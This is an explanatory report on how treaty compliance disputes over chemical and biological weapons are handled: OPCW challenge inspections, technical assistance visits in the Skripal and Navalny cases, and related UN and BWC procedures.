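# Challenge inspections and multilateral fact-finding in treaty compliance disputes

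## What happens when one treaty member accuses another of cheating?

Challenge inspections and multilateral fact-finding are procedures for examining an accusation that a state has broken an arms control treaty or the laws of war. In July 2026 the United States accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons and, The National reported, demanded immediate and unrestricted access for international inspectors. Washington could have gone further and requested a challenge inspection under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a short-notice visit that Sudan would have had no legal right to refuse. Four months later the case had led to requests for clarification and an offer of technical help, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026), but no state was reported to have requested a challenge inspection.

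A compliance dispute arises when one state party (a state that has joined the treaty, also called a member) accuses another of breaching the treaty and the other denies it. What can happen next depends a good deal on the treaty, because some treaties have inspectors and a governing council and others have almost nothing comparable.

### The treaties and the bodies behind them

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use in war, and states attached so many reservations that it worked largely as a promise not to use them first (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the newer treaty through three organs.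 All members sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which is ultimately responsible for compliance. The Executive Council, whose 41 seats rotate among the members, handles compliance concerns between the annual conferences. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, including inspectors, under a Director-General. It supplies verified facts to the other two organs, which judge whether a member has complied.

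The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ and toxin weapons but has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have created one, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A member that suspects another of cheating can either call a formal consultative meeting of all the parties under Article V or lodge a complaint with the UN Security Council under Article VI.

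The Security Council has fifteen members and can order measures that bind every state. A resolution needs nine votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. This veto can affect disputes under the chemical weapons treaty as well as the biological one, because the OPCW's organs can also refer grave cases to the Council.

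The UN Secretary-General has separate authority to investigate alleged uses of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The General Assembly established this authority in 1987, and the Security Council reaffirmed it in 1988. Any UN member may report an alleged use, and the Secretary-General may then send a team to establish the facts. The UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps a roster of experts and laboratories nominated by governments, but there is no standing corps of investigators. Since 1997 the OPCW has handled chemical allegations, except where they concern a country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, the mechanism is the only international means of investigating alleged biological attacks.

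The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission belongs to a different branch of law. This standing panel of fifteen experts, established under the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, deals with serious violations of the laws of war, whatever weapon is used.

### Consultation, fact-finding, attribution, decision

Public argument about a suspected breach tends to run together four steps that the treaties, and the bodies that apply them, keep apart.

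Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member may consult another by asking it directly for clarification. The other member then has ten days to answer and explain how the answer resolves the matter. The requesting member may also send its question through the Executive Council, in which case the Director-General must forward it within 24 hours and the same ten-day limit applies. A member that finds the reply inadequate can ask again, and the Council may have a group of experts examine the available information and write a factual report. After that, the Council and then the full Conference can meet in special session, and either may recommend measures.

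These exchanges take place in writing, and the accused state decides what goes into its answer. The state requesting clarification may already have reached a conclusion. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that five European states put questions to Russia through the Council on 5 March 2026 and that Russia replied on 13 March, within the deadline. The questions concerned the death of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in a Russian prison. Two days before the reply, Germany's deputy representative requested answers and, in the same speech, told the Council that Russia had poisoned Navalny twice (Korczynski, 2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany*). The accused state can also use the procedure. When 45 states questioned Russia in 2021 over an earlier poisoning of Navalny, Russia sent its own request to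 the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Sweden, then circulated an assessment of their replies (Russia, 2021).

Fact-finding establishes whether a toxic chemical was present, which one it was, and whether the injuries and debris fit its use as a weapon. Trapp cites the legal scholar Thilo Marauhn, who considers this the first and decisive step and leaves the legal and political assessment to the OPCW's political organs. He argues that inspectors must relate their findings to the specific suspicion but need not settle in advance what the Executive Council will conclude.

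Attribution means identifying who committed a violation. A laboratory can identify chlorine in a soil sample without being able to tell which army released it, and investigators may have a mandate to establish whether a chemical was used but not who used it. In Ukraine, three Secretariat reports had confirmed violations along the front line by the time of the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, but the UK was still pressing the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators. For Syria, the OPCW has a unit with that task, the Investigation and Identification Team. The British ambassador, Rampling, in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, welcomed the team's report holding the former Assad government responsible for an attack at Kafr Zita in 2016. Attribution investigations divide the membership, and Trapp describes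 a growing controversy over whether they are wise, or even lawful.

Deciding that a breach occurred is a political act, and the chemical weapons treaty is vague about who decides. During the negotiations, some delegations insisted that each state would judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to judge for everyone. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council does have this power. In practice, states decide both individually and collectively. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the United States made its finding against Sudan under a 1991 American statute and then imposed its own sanctions. The members acted collectively in April 2021, when the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation after Syria missed a deadline for correcting its violations, according to the Syrian Network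 for Human Rights. The members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, AP reported. The Conference can also recommend collective measures by all members, but the use of force remains a matter for the Security Council.

### Inspections, and the votes that start or stop them

Most OPCW inspections are routine and imply no accusation. Members declare their chemical weapons, their former weapons plants and certain industrial sites, and inspectors visit those places on a schedule or after a random draw. These inspections are numerous, and the United Kingdom wants the OPCW to return to 241 inspections of industry a year. But routine inspectors compare a plant with what its government has declared about it, so they don't visit plants that the government has left out.

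Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may request a challenge inspection of any facility or location, declared or not, on another member's territory or anywhere else under its control. The request must include the information behind the suspicion, and the inspection's sole purpose is to establish facts relevant to it. The accused state has to let the team in. It may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty under rules known as managed access, but it must still make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. If the suspicion concerns the use of chemical weapons, the inspectors follow a separate part of the treaty's Verification Annex, written for investigations of alleged use. Successive review conferences of the treaty's members have told the Secretariat to stay ready for both kinds of inspection, and the third asked it to improve its readiness (OPCW, 2025).

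Voting rules determine whether a challenge inspection goes ahead. A green-light rule requires enough members to vote in favour before an inspection can begin, while a red-light rule lets it proceed unless enough members vote to stop it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a red-light rule. Its Executive Council has 12 hours after receiving a request to stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority of all its members, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote.

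The voting rule strongly favours the requesting state. Blocking an inspection takes three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if just eleven members don't vote against it. Under the Council's ordinary rule for matters of substance, a request would need the support of two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, and fourteen members could block it by withholding their support. The ordinary rule does apply after the inspectors have reported, when the Council reviews whether a breach took place and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. A state with only a dozen supporters on the Council could therefore get inspectors into a suspect site but fail to win a finding afterwards.

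The Security Council investigates a complaint under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention only if at least nine members vote in favor and no permanent member votes against.

### From the site to the laboratory

The accused state can contest the evidence investigators collect, whatever procedure brought them to the site. Investigators therefore keep a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each sample or file from collection to analysis. They seal and number each sample on site and log every transfer, so that the laboratory can check that it received what the team collected. A gap in the record allows the accused state to allege tampering, although the gap does not prove that any occurred.

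The difficulty is greatest when a government with a stake in the dispute gathered the material itself. Ukraine's government supplied the evidence in its case, and the United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* commended it for doing so "in accordance with the highest international standards". Physical samples are only part of the evidence. In The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026), Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW investigator, thought leaked footage of chlorine bombs was consistent with a weapons programme but insufficient to show use. To show use, he said, investigators would have to interview people who were present.

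At least two designated laboratories analyse any samples that leave the inspected site, so that the result does not depend on one government's chemists. Designated laboratories are national laboratories that have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests, in which they must identify chemicals in samples of unknown content, and they must keep passing to retain their status. The Secretary-General's roster has looser requirements, since a laboratory needs only a government's nomination to join.

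### The procedures compared

A state that suspects a breach or has suffered an attack can use seven procedures. One is the technical assistance visit, in which the OPCW sends experts at the invitation of the state where an incident happened or a victim received treatment.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Who can block it | Who goes in | May it name a culprit? | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
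| Challenge inspection (chemical) | Any member | Executive Council, by three-quarters of all members within 12 hours | OPCW inspectors whom the Director-General selects | The team reports facts; the Council considers whether a breach occurred | Never |
| Request for clarification (chemical) | Any member, directly or through the Council | Nobody, though the accused can answer evasively | Nobody; experts may study the information | No | At least four since 2021: two to Russia, one to Sudan, and one from Russia to four European states |
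| Technical assistance visit (chemical) | The state where the incident happened or a victim received treatment | No other member | OPCW experts | No | Several, including the United Kingdom (2018), Germany (2020) and Ukraine (reports from 2024) |
| Formal consultative meeting (biological, Article V) | Any member | Nobody can stop the meeting; any member can prevent an agreed conclusion | Nobody | Only if all agree, the accused included | Twice: Cuba (1997), Russia (2022) |
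| Complaint to the Security Council (biological, Article VI) | Any member | Any permanent member by veto, or seven members by withholding their votes | Whomever the Security Council appoints | If the Security Council so instructs | Once: Russia (2022); no investigation followed |
| Secretary-General's Mechanism | The Secretary-General, after a report from any UN member | The state that controls the site, by refusing entry | Experts from the roster | Its task is to establish facts; the Syria team of 2013 had no mandate to assign blame | Chemical allegations only: the Iran–Iraq war, Mozambique and Azerbaijan (1992), Syria (2013) |
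| International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission | A state that has accepted its authority, against another that has; otherwise both sides together | A state that has not accepted its authority, by withholding consent | Commission members, with one further person chosen by each side | It reports facts and recommendations to the parties in confidence | One field investigation, in eastern Ukraine (2017), by agreement with a regional security organisation |

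No team in the table can force its way into a site, but a state does not always have the right to refuse entry. A state that turned away the OPCW's inspectors on a challenge inspection would be breaking the treaty, whereas a state that refuses entry to the Secretary-General's experts may be breaking no rule. A technical assistance visit avoids this problem because the host has invited the team, but the team can reach only places and patients within the host's control. The laboratory or depot that the weapon came from may well be across a border, where the experts have no right to go.

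## How would a Chemical Weapons Convention challenge inspection work?

A challenge inspection can reach a laboratory or depot that an invited team cannot, because every member agreed to admit such inspections when it joined the treaty. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members the right to request one, and Part X of the Verification Annex sets out in 61 paragraphs what the inspectors and their hosts must do and when. No member had used this right by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and no request has been reported since. The evidence on how an inspection would run therefore comes from the treaty text, an expert workshop and practice runs.

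### Asking first, or going straight to inspection

A state that suspects a violation can begin by requesting clarification. The other state must answer within ten days, but all the stages of the procedure together can take months. Article IX, as reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets no deadline for an expert group's report, if the Council asks for one.

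Both states may attend a special session of the Council on the dispute, even if neither holds a seat. The requesting state can take the matter to a special session of the full Conference if its doubt remains 60 days after its first question, or sooner if it considers the matter urgent. Two states may also agree to arrange an inspection between themselves.

A state may request an inspection without first consulting the state it suspects. Under the convention, members "should, whenever possible" try to clear up doubts among themselves first, but the same sentence preserves their right to request an inspection. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) records the views of 28 experts from eight countries who met in Washington in May 2002. The experts read "should" as advice rather than a legal duty. They thought many governments would take a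 request without prior private talks as an insult, but that raising the concern first would warn the suspected state and might give it time to remove evidence. They preferred talks for minor concerns, but thought a state with evidence of weapons production, or of repeated refusal to declare a plant, should go straight to an inspection.

### An "anywhere, any time" right and how it was softened

Tucker explains that the negotiators designed challenge inspections as a "safety net" for undeclared sites that routine inspectors do not visit, and expected them to deter cheating as well as detect it. Article IX covers "any facility or location" so that a violator cannot avoid inspection by choosing an exempt kind of site. It provides for an inspection "anywhere without delay" so that the violator has less time to clean up. Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector, considers this mechanism the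 most significant aspect of the treaty.

A right to inspect anywhere at any time also exposes the secrets of every state that grants it. Trapp, who advised on the negotiations, notes that challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use took up much of the negotiating time and a significant share of the treaty's text. The negotiators kept "anywhere" almost intact, exempting no category of building, but they limited "any time". The accused state can keep inspectors outside an undeclared site for four and a half days after they land, and it can negotiate over what they see once they are inside.

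Domestic law can also restrict inspectors' access. The accused state must allow the greatest degree of access, but may take account of constitutional rules on property and searches. In the United States, Tucker reports, officials would need a criminal warrant if the owner of a private site refused entry, and a separate warrant for each owner if there were several. Most other countries require no warrant from a magistrate. Part X forbids a state to use its legal or security protections to conceal a violation, though inspectors who are refused entry may have trouble telling whether it is doing so.

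### The timetable

The Washington workshop worked through an invented case in which the United States suspects the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon of making chemical agents at the Chamberlain Facility. The state-owned complex has about 50 structures, none of them declared. A worker has told an American paediatrician that a plant there was making "gas warfare agents". American intelligence has intercepted a call between two plant managers about missing ingredients for a defence ministry order, and infrared images show unusual activity at night.

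The table compares what happens in the invented case with the limits in Article IX and Part X. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces Part X. Hours are counted from when the first inspectors land at the point of entry, the airport or port where a team enters the country.

| Step | Treaty limit for an undeclared site | Invented case |
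|---|---|---|
| Director-General acknowledges the request | Within 1 hour | Request delivered at 7.45 a.m., Monday 1 July |
| Council may stop the inspection | Within 12 hours of receiving the request | Council meets at 1 p.m. and lacks the votes |
| Accused state learns the location | At least 12 hours before the planned arrival | 4 a.m., Tuesday 2 July |
| First inspectors land | As soon as possible | 5 p.m., Tuesday (hour 0) |
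| Accused state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Hour 12 | No time given |
| Talks on the perimeter end at the point of entry | Hour 24 | Hour 28 |
| Team reaches the perimeter | Hour 36 | Hour 33 |
| Team gets inside | As soon as possible, at latest hour 108 | Hour 108 |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours after access, unless both sides extend it | Hour 192 |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team returns to its base | No time given |
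| Draft final report | 20 days after the inspection | No time given |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection | No time given |

The workshop's scenario departs from the treaty's timetable at one point. Erehwon keeps the advance team at the airport until the other inspectors and their equipment arrive, and agrees on a perimeter only at hour 28. Under Part X, the talks at the airport should have ended at hour 24, and Erehwon should then have taken the team to its own proposed perimeter.

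Inspections of declared sites proceed faster. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing. At most of these sites, the briefing and discussion of the inspection plan may then delay entry by no more than three hours.

### From the request to the airport

Before requesting an inspection, a state may ask the Director-General whether the Secretariat could act immediately. The request must identify the accused state and the point of entry, give the size and type of the site, and name the requesting state's observer. It must also specify the suspected breach and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and, if necessary, helps the requesting state complete it.

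Neither Article IX nor Part X sets a standard of proof. In the hypothetical case, the inspectors' mandate mentions a report by an American citizen and some photographs, but not the intercepted call. The workshop's experts thought governments would rely on press reports and other open sources wherever they could, and hold back sensitive intelligence because anything shown to the Council's members would probably leak.

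The requesting state can leave the site's location out of its request and withhold it until shortly before the Director-General must tell the inspected state, 12 hours before the team is due to land. This preserves some surprise, although a government that is making weapons at only one place will know which place the inspectors want to see.

In the hypothetical case, the Council meets that afternoon but falls short of the 31 votes needed to stop the inspection. The experts doubted that the Council could always convene in time, because many delegates were based in Brussels rather than The Hague and some would need instructions from their capitals. But the inspection goes ahead if the Council fails to meet, and the Council's deliberations are not allowed to delay the team.

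The Director-General chooses the inspectors and decides how many to send, excluding nationals of either state in the dispute. Erehwon gets a team of 30. The flights are nearly full, so four people go ahead and the other 26 follow the next day on three flights, with 6,000 kilograms of equipment.

### Waiting at the fence

The requesting state draws a boundary around the area it wants inspected, at least ten metres outside any building. The accused state can accept this requested perimeter or propose an alternative, which must enclose the whole requested area and should stay close to its boundary. The line they agree on becomes the final perimeter. If they cannot agree, talks continue at the site for up to 72 hours, after which the accused state's line becomes final. The 108-hour limit is the sum of these 72 hours and the 36 hours allowed for reaching the site.

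A larger perimeter can help the accused state, even though it doesn't put the requested area out of bounds. Tucker notes that it keeps the inspectors farther from sensitive buildings while they wait and gives the state more places to hide things it has taken out of those buildings. Erehwon proposes a line beyond the railway, the highway and the river. The Secretariat prefers a short delay to a long argument, so it accepts most of the proposal but moves the line back to the near bank of the river.

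While they wait, the inspectors watch the exits and may take air, soil, wipe and effluent samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They can inspect departing vehicles, though the host may restrict what they see inside. They have no right to search people, private cars leaving the site or anything going in, so an employee could drive away with incriminating files. During one practice inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed, so the inspectors had to concentrate on tankers and large trucks carrying drums.

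The record of the first hours is weaker still. Until the team reaches the perimeter, the accused state normally monitors the site's exits itself, and it can wait up to 12 hours after the team lands to start. It may hand over traffic logs, photographs or video, or let some inspectors do the monitoring. According to Tucker, the OPCW thought self-monitoring had no credibility.

By hour 33, the perimeter is settled and the team is at the site, but Erehwon's government keeps it outside for another 75 hours, claiming that inspections begin at hour 108. Part X requires access "as soon as possible" and sets hour 108 as the outer limit, so Erehwon's reading is hard to defend. But the US Department of Defense similarly considered the full 108 hours an absolute right, a position the workshop recorded as controversial.

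### Managed access inside the site

Under managed access, the team and its host negotiate how much the inspectors may see in each place. Part X lists protective measures the host can take, such as removing papers from offices, covering equipment and logging off computers. The host can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room.

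A host that restricts access must try to settle the suspicion another way. It might lift part of a shroud or let inspectors look into a closed room from the doorway. At a pilot plant with a secret manufacturing process, the team could wait at the door while one member walked through and checked for weapons.

The host can also let inspectors pick a sample of buildings or rooms. In Erehwon's research laboratory they may enter five of the 15 rooms, chosen at random by number. All five are empty and dimly lit. On the way out the team leader sees what looks like a high-security area and asks to enter, but the escorts refuse because its rooms were not drawn. If the prohibited work occupied one room, the inspectors had a one-in-three chance of drawing it. If it occupied two, they had a 57 per cent chance of drawing at least one. The experts concluded that random selection works best where the buildings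 look alike and serve the same purpose, as in a row of storage bunkers. Several experts would have preferred the team to walk through the whole laboratory with the doors open and then choose five rooms to examine closely.

Sampling is slow. The Secretariat estimated in 2002 that a team could collect and analyse on site only two soil or wipe samples, two or three liquid samples and one or two waste water samples. To get results before leaving, the team should take the samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends. Newer equipment may have raised those numbers. The OPCW also required software that hides part of the result to protect trade secrets. At its strictest setting, the software reports only whether the sample contains any chemical from Schedule 1, the treaty's list of warfare agents and their closest precursors, without identifying it. A new agent not on the treaty's lists would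 not show up at all, so the team would have to send the sample to an outside laboratory.

Erehwon refuses to let the team sample some drums that appear to hold chemical waste. As the treaty requires, it offers other evidence, in this case effluent from the treatment plant, and tests of the effluent find no Schedule 1 chemicals. But the plant also treats waste from other factories in the area, so the result is weak evidence about the drums. The experts maintained that a host can use a managed-access technique only if the inspectors agree to it, which gives the team a basis for objecting. The team cannot force Erehwon to allow sampling, but it can describe the refusal in its report.

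Inspectors can find it as hard to reach people and records as to enter rooms. Erehwon sends the whole workforce home except the manager, supposedly to make the inspectors' work easier, leaving them almost nobody to interview. Inspectors may ask to see production logs, invoices and overtime sheets, which could reveal activity even after a plant has cleared away other evidence of it. Computer files were harder to examine in 2002, because the OPCW did not recruit specialists in computer forensics and the host could restrict access to its systems.

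### The requesting state's observer

If the accused state agrees, the requesting state may send one observer, who can be a national of its own or a third country. A refusal goes into the final report. The observer may accompany the team to the perimeter, enter the site as far as the accused state allows, and contact the requesting state's embassy throughout the inspection. The team must keep the observer informed and consider any recommendations, but need not follow them. The requesting state pays for the observer's stay.

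The observer may have information that the requesting state left out of its request, which could help the inspectors, but the host sees a foreign official who doesn't share the inspectors' duty to protect sensitive data. Erehwon puts the observer on a different hotel floor from the inspectors and prevents them from visiting one another. In a British practice inspection, the hosts confined the person playing the observer to a small room because he had instructions to collect intelligence, but he then called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. The experts advised giving observers enough access to confirm that the inspectors had worked thoroughly.

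### The report and who pays

The final report contains the team's findings of fact and its assessment of how much access and cooperation it received. The accused state sees a draft and can ask the Secretariat to withhold confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. It can propose other changes, which the Secretariat can accept or reject. Every member receives the final report, but detailed information about the suspected breach stays in an appendix at the Secretariat.

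The requesting and inspected states may take part in the Executive Council's review, which also covers whether the request fell within the treaty's scope. If the Council finds that the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection, it must examine whether that state should bear any of the inspection's costs.

A report that finds no breach does not by itself make the requesting state liable, because whether that state abused its right to request an inspection is a separate question. In the invented case, Erehwon's deputy foreign minister calls the request frivolous because the inspectors found no credible evidence, and he demands expenses, lost profits and punitive damages. Article IX does not mention punitive damages, and the Council would need a two-thirds majority to find abuse.

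The inspectors leave Erehwon having had some access to every structure, but with several questions unanswered. The workshop's experts expected real inspections to end similarly. They thought a government with filled munitions in a building would refuse entry, since refusal would do it less political damage than discovery. Inspectors could realistically hope for at most a "whiff of cordite", a pattern of discrepancies that pointed to a violation without proving it. That judgment dates from 2002 and rests on an invented case, but the rules have not changed since.

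### What practice inspections found

By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had run practice inspections. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the workshop that British officials had concluded from practice at their own government sites that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access, provided they prepared it carefully. This is encouraging for managed access, although the British government had no reason to conceal anything from its own mock inspectors.

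Inspections depended on how both sides behaved as well as on the rules. Inspectors grew suspicious when their hosts seemed too helpful, because they felt they were being led. Tension rose when either side was pushy or defensive. Walker advised hosts to admit when they didn't know an answer and then find it, and warned inspectors against letting the mission become centred on their equipment.

Other practice runs exposed more ordinary problems. In Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard. Hosts at American military sites tended to make their briefings as uninformative as possible. All these exercises used teams of about ten, so they did little to test whether the OPCW could manage 30 inspectors at a large complex.

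The OPCW has also held its own exercises. One, announced on 27 October 2011, began with a mock request in The Hague and continued at an undisclosed location in Thailand, the first Asian host (OPCW, 2011). The OPCW later counted 29 training events and 1,634 participant days in one reporting period, though these covered several kinds of mission (OPCW, 2022). In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised reconnaissance, sampling and chain of custody with live chemical agents in Slovakia.

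### Could the OPCW carry one out now?

In July 2025 the Director-General told the Executive Council that the Secretariat had maintained its readiness. The staff have more field experience than in 2002, much of it from Syria, and the OPCW has created an Office of Special Missions to organise non-routine work. A situation centre supports teams around the clock. But inspectors may normally serve only seven years, which makes specialist skills hard to keep. In November 2024 the members authorised the Director-General to rehire former inspectors, and the Secretariat reports a noticeable improvement. Its update lists who attended each course but gives no results showing how well a full team performed.

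Members have left more obvious gaps in the arrangements for inspections. OPCW reported that, at the end of May 2025, 144 of the 193 members had issued or promised two-year visas for inspectors, or did not require visas from inspectors with UN travel documents. Another 29 offered visas for a year or less, and 20 had given no usable answer. Fifty-one members had not designated a point of entry, although a challenge request must name one, and 107 had no radio frequencies on record for inspectors to use.

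Transport is another weakness. The negotiators considered buying aircraft for the OPCW but judged the cost too high, so its teams generally travel on commercial flights. A chartered plane needs diplomatic clearance, and only 94 members had given the OPCW a clearance number or explained how it could get one quickly. The Secretariat warned that air transport would be crucial where commercial flights were limited, such as in conflict areas. A team could probably reach a peaceful country within a day or two if the country had regular flights and its paperwork in order. Getting 30 people and several tonnes of equipment into a country at war, such as Sudan, would be much harder, even if the government cooperated.

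Money may be the tighter limit. The OPCW's 2002 budget set aside no separate money for challenge inspections, and the workshop's experts expected the cost to come out of routine inspections unless members created a contingency fund. According to Trapp, the Syrian missions usually relied on trust funds, which depend on extra contributions from willing governments. Any shortfall in the regular budget would therefore leave fewer inspectors available for a challenge inspection and make it harder to divert money to one. The United Kingdom's call to restore industry inspections to their earlier number suggests that routine work has already shrunk. The OPCW could still send a team on request, but it might have to cancel visits to declared plants to pay for it.

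## What did OPCW technical assistance establish in the Skripal, Navalny and Ukraine cases?

Article VIII, paragraph 38(e), of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the legal basis for technical assistance visits. It requires the Technical Secretariat to give members technical assistance and evaluation, including evaluation of chemicals the treaty does not list. Britain, Germany and Ukraine have requested visits under this clause over attacks they blamed on Russia.

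A member state submits a request for technical assistance to the Director-General, who decides whether to send a team. The Executive Council does not vote on the request, and the accused state has no say because the team works only in the country that invited it. The team can identify a substance and confirm who was exposed to it, but it does not determine who was responsible.

The Secretariat cannot start a visit itself. In March 2026, after months of allegations about Sudan, the Director-General told the Council that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

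The requesting state therefore has a great deal of control, since it defines the task, chooses which evidence to hand over and decides whether the findings become public. But the Secretariat requires the host to sign an agreement on the team's privileges and immunities, patients to consent to the use of their samples and records, and designated laboratories to do the analysis.

### Salisbury and Amesbury, 2018

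On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. It also poisoned his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nicholas Bailey. British government chemists identified the agent as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents first developed in the Soviet Union. Britain accused Russia of the poisoning and then asked the OPCW to check the identification.

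An advance party arrived on 19 March, and the full team worked from 21 to 23 March. According to OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), the team checked the three patients' identities against photographic documents, collected blood from each and took samples at places that might still be contaminated. It also received portions of samples the British authorities had taken earlier, so that the designated laboratories could check the British results. British officials told the team which chemical they had found. That could have steered the analysis, but the laboratories also had samples that OPCW had held in its custody from the start.

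In a statement titled *OPCW Executive Council meeting*, Britain told the Council on 18 April that all four laboratories had detected the nerve agent. The OPCW's public summary confirmed the British identification and added that the chemical was almost free of impurities, but it mentioned neither Novichok nor Russia. The Secretariat put the chemical's name and structure in a classified report available to members. Britain argued that such purity pointed to a highly sophisticated laboratory. That inference is reasonable, but more than one country has such laboratories, so the case against Russia needed evidence beyond the OPCW's chemical analysis.

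On 4 April, before the results came out, the Executive Council voted on Russia's proposal for a joint investigation with Britain. Six members voted in favour, 15 voted against and 17 abstained, leaving the proposal far short of the 28 votes it needed. Because so many members abstained, the vote is poor evidence of how many thought Russia guilty.

Britain made another request after a nerve agent injured Charles Rowley and killed Dawn Sturgess in nearby Amesbury that summer. The team took blood from Rowley, attended Sturgess's post-mortem and collected tissue with her next of kin's consent. It returned in August to sample a small bottle that police had seized at Rowley's home. OPCW (2018) had announced that two designated laboratories would analyse the samples from this case.

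The bottle held the same chemical as that found in Salisbury, at a concentration of 97 to 98 per cent. According to OPCW's second *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), the laboratories could not tell whether both came from the same production batch. Chemists compare batches by their impurities, but nobody knew how the bottle had been stored, and air and moisture had affected the Salisbury samples.

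The OPCW thus found that the same chemical was used in both incidents, but it did not attribute either to Russia. More than seven years later, in December 2025, a British inquiry concluded that Russia was responsible for Sturgess's death. Rampling told the Council that Sturgess had handled a perfume bottle that Russian intelligence agents discarded after using it to poison the Skripals.

### Navalny in 2020

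Alexei Navalny fell ill on 20 August 2020 on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow. The plane made an emergency landing in Omsk, where he was taken to hospital, and two days later an air ambulance flew him to the Charité hospital in Berlin. The suspected poisoning had happened in Russia, but Germany could request an OPCW visit because he was in its care.

Germany requested technical assistance on 4 September, and the team reached Berlin the next day. German officials restricted the team to collecting samples from Navalny and gave it no other information, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020). On 6 September the team confirmed his identity and watched hospital staff take blood and urine samples. The OPCW Laboratory sent the samples for analysis only after Germany asked it to on 11 September.

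Two designated laboratories found traces of a cholinesterase inhibitor, a chemical that blocks an enzyme the body needs to stop nerve signals. The traces resembled those of Novichok agents listed in Schedule 1, but the compound itself was not listed. Members had added four Novichok entries to the schedule in response to the Salisbury attack, and these took effect only ten weeks before Navalny fell ill.

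Using the poison broke the treaty even though the chemical was not on the list. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) explains that the treaty's general-purpose criterion bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. Listing adds a duty to declare and destroy the chemical, so a government may find it easier to hide an unlisted agent from routine inspectors.

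The laboratories established that Navalny had been exposed, but their results could not by themselves show where or when. Russian officials used this gap to suggest that the chemical had entered his samples after he left Russia. Maire's report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, *Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2022), rejected that account, citing five separate tests and ample medical evidence that the poisoning preceded Navalny's illness on the flight.

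### Why Russia's own visit never took place

Russia asked for its own technical assistance visit in October 2020. Its ambassador to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, invited experts to Moscow to discuss the test results from Omsk and Berlin. They would then study the remaining Omsk samples alongside Russian specialists in a St Petersburg laboratory, using equipment and reagents that the OPCW brought.

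Letters that OPCW (2020) published show that the talks broke down over immunities and Navalny's consent. The Director-General asked Russia to sign an immunities agreement. Shulgin replied that OPCW inspectors had worked in Russia for years without difficulty, but the Director-General pointed out that their existing protections covered inspections of industry and weapons destruction, not assistance visits. The Director-General also required Navalny's consent to the use of his medical records and samples. Shulgin expected Navalny to refuse and argued that Russian criminal procedure allowed investigators to proceed without him. The two sides agreed to keep the visit confidential.

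The joint study was the hardest point to agree on. Shulgin called it "of key importance", but the Director-General said it fell outside OPCW procedures and offered to immediately send any Russian samples to designated laboratories.

Shulgin argued that the requesting state alone should set the terms of a visit, as he believed Britain, Germany and Malaysia had done. He had a point about the scope of the work, since Germany had limited the experts to a single patient. But Britain and Germany had both signed immunities agreements, and neither had analysed samples jointly with the OPCW. Russia was asking for exceptions to both practices. It wanted the visit by 11 December. On 9 December the Director-General replied that his experts could leave immediately if Russia met the conditions, but no visit followed.

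### The questions of 2021

In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members put questions to Russia under Article IX. Russia sent its own questions on 7 October to Britain, Germany, France, Sweden and the Secretariat. The four governments replied on 18 October. Russia found none of the replies reasonable, and in November it listed the questions it still wanted answered in its *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021).

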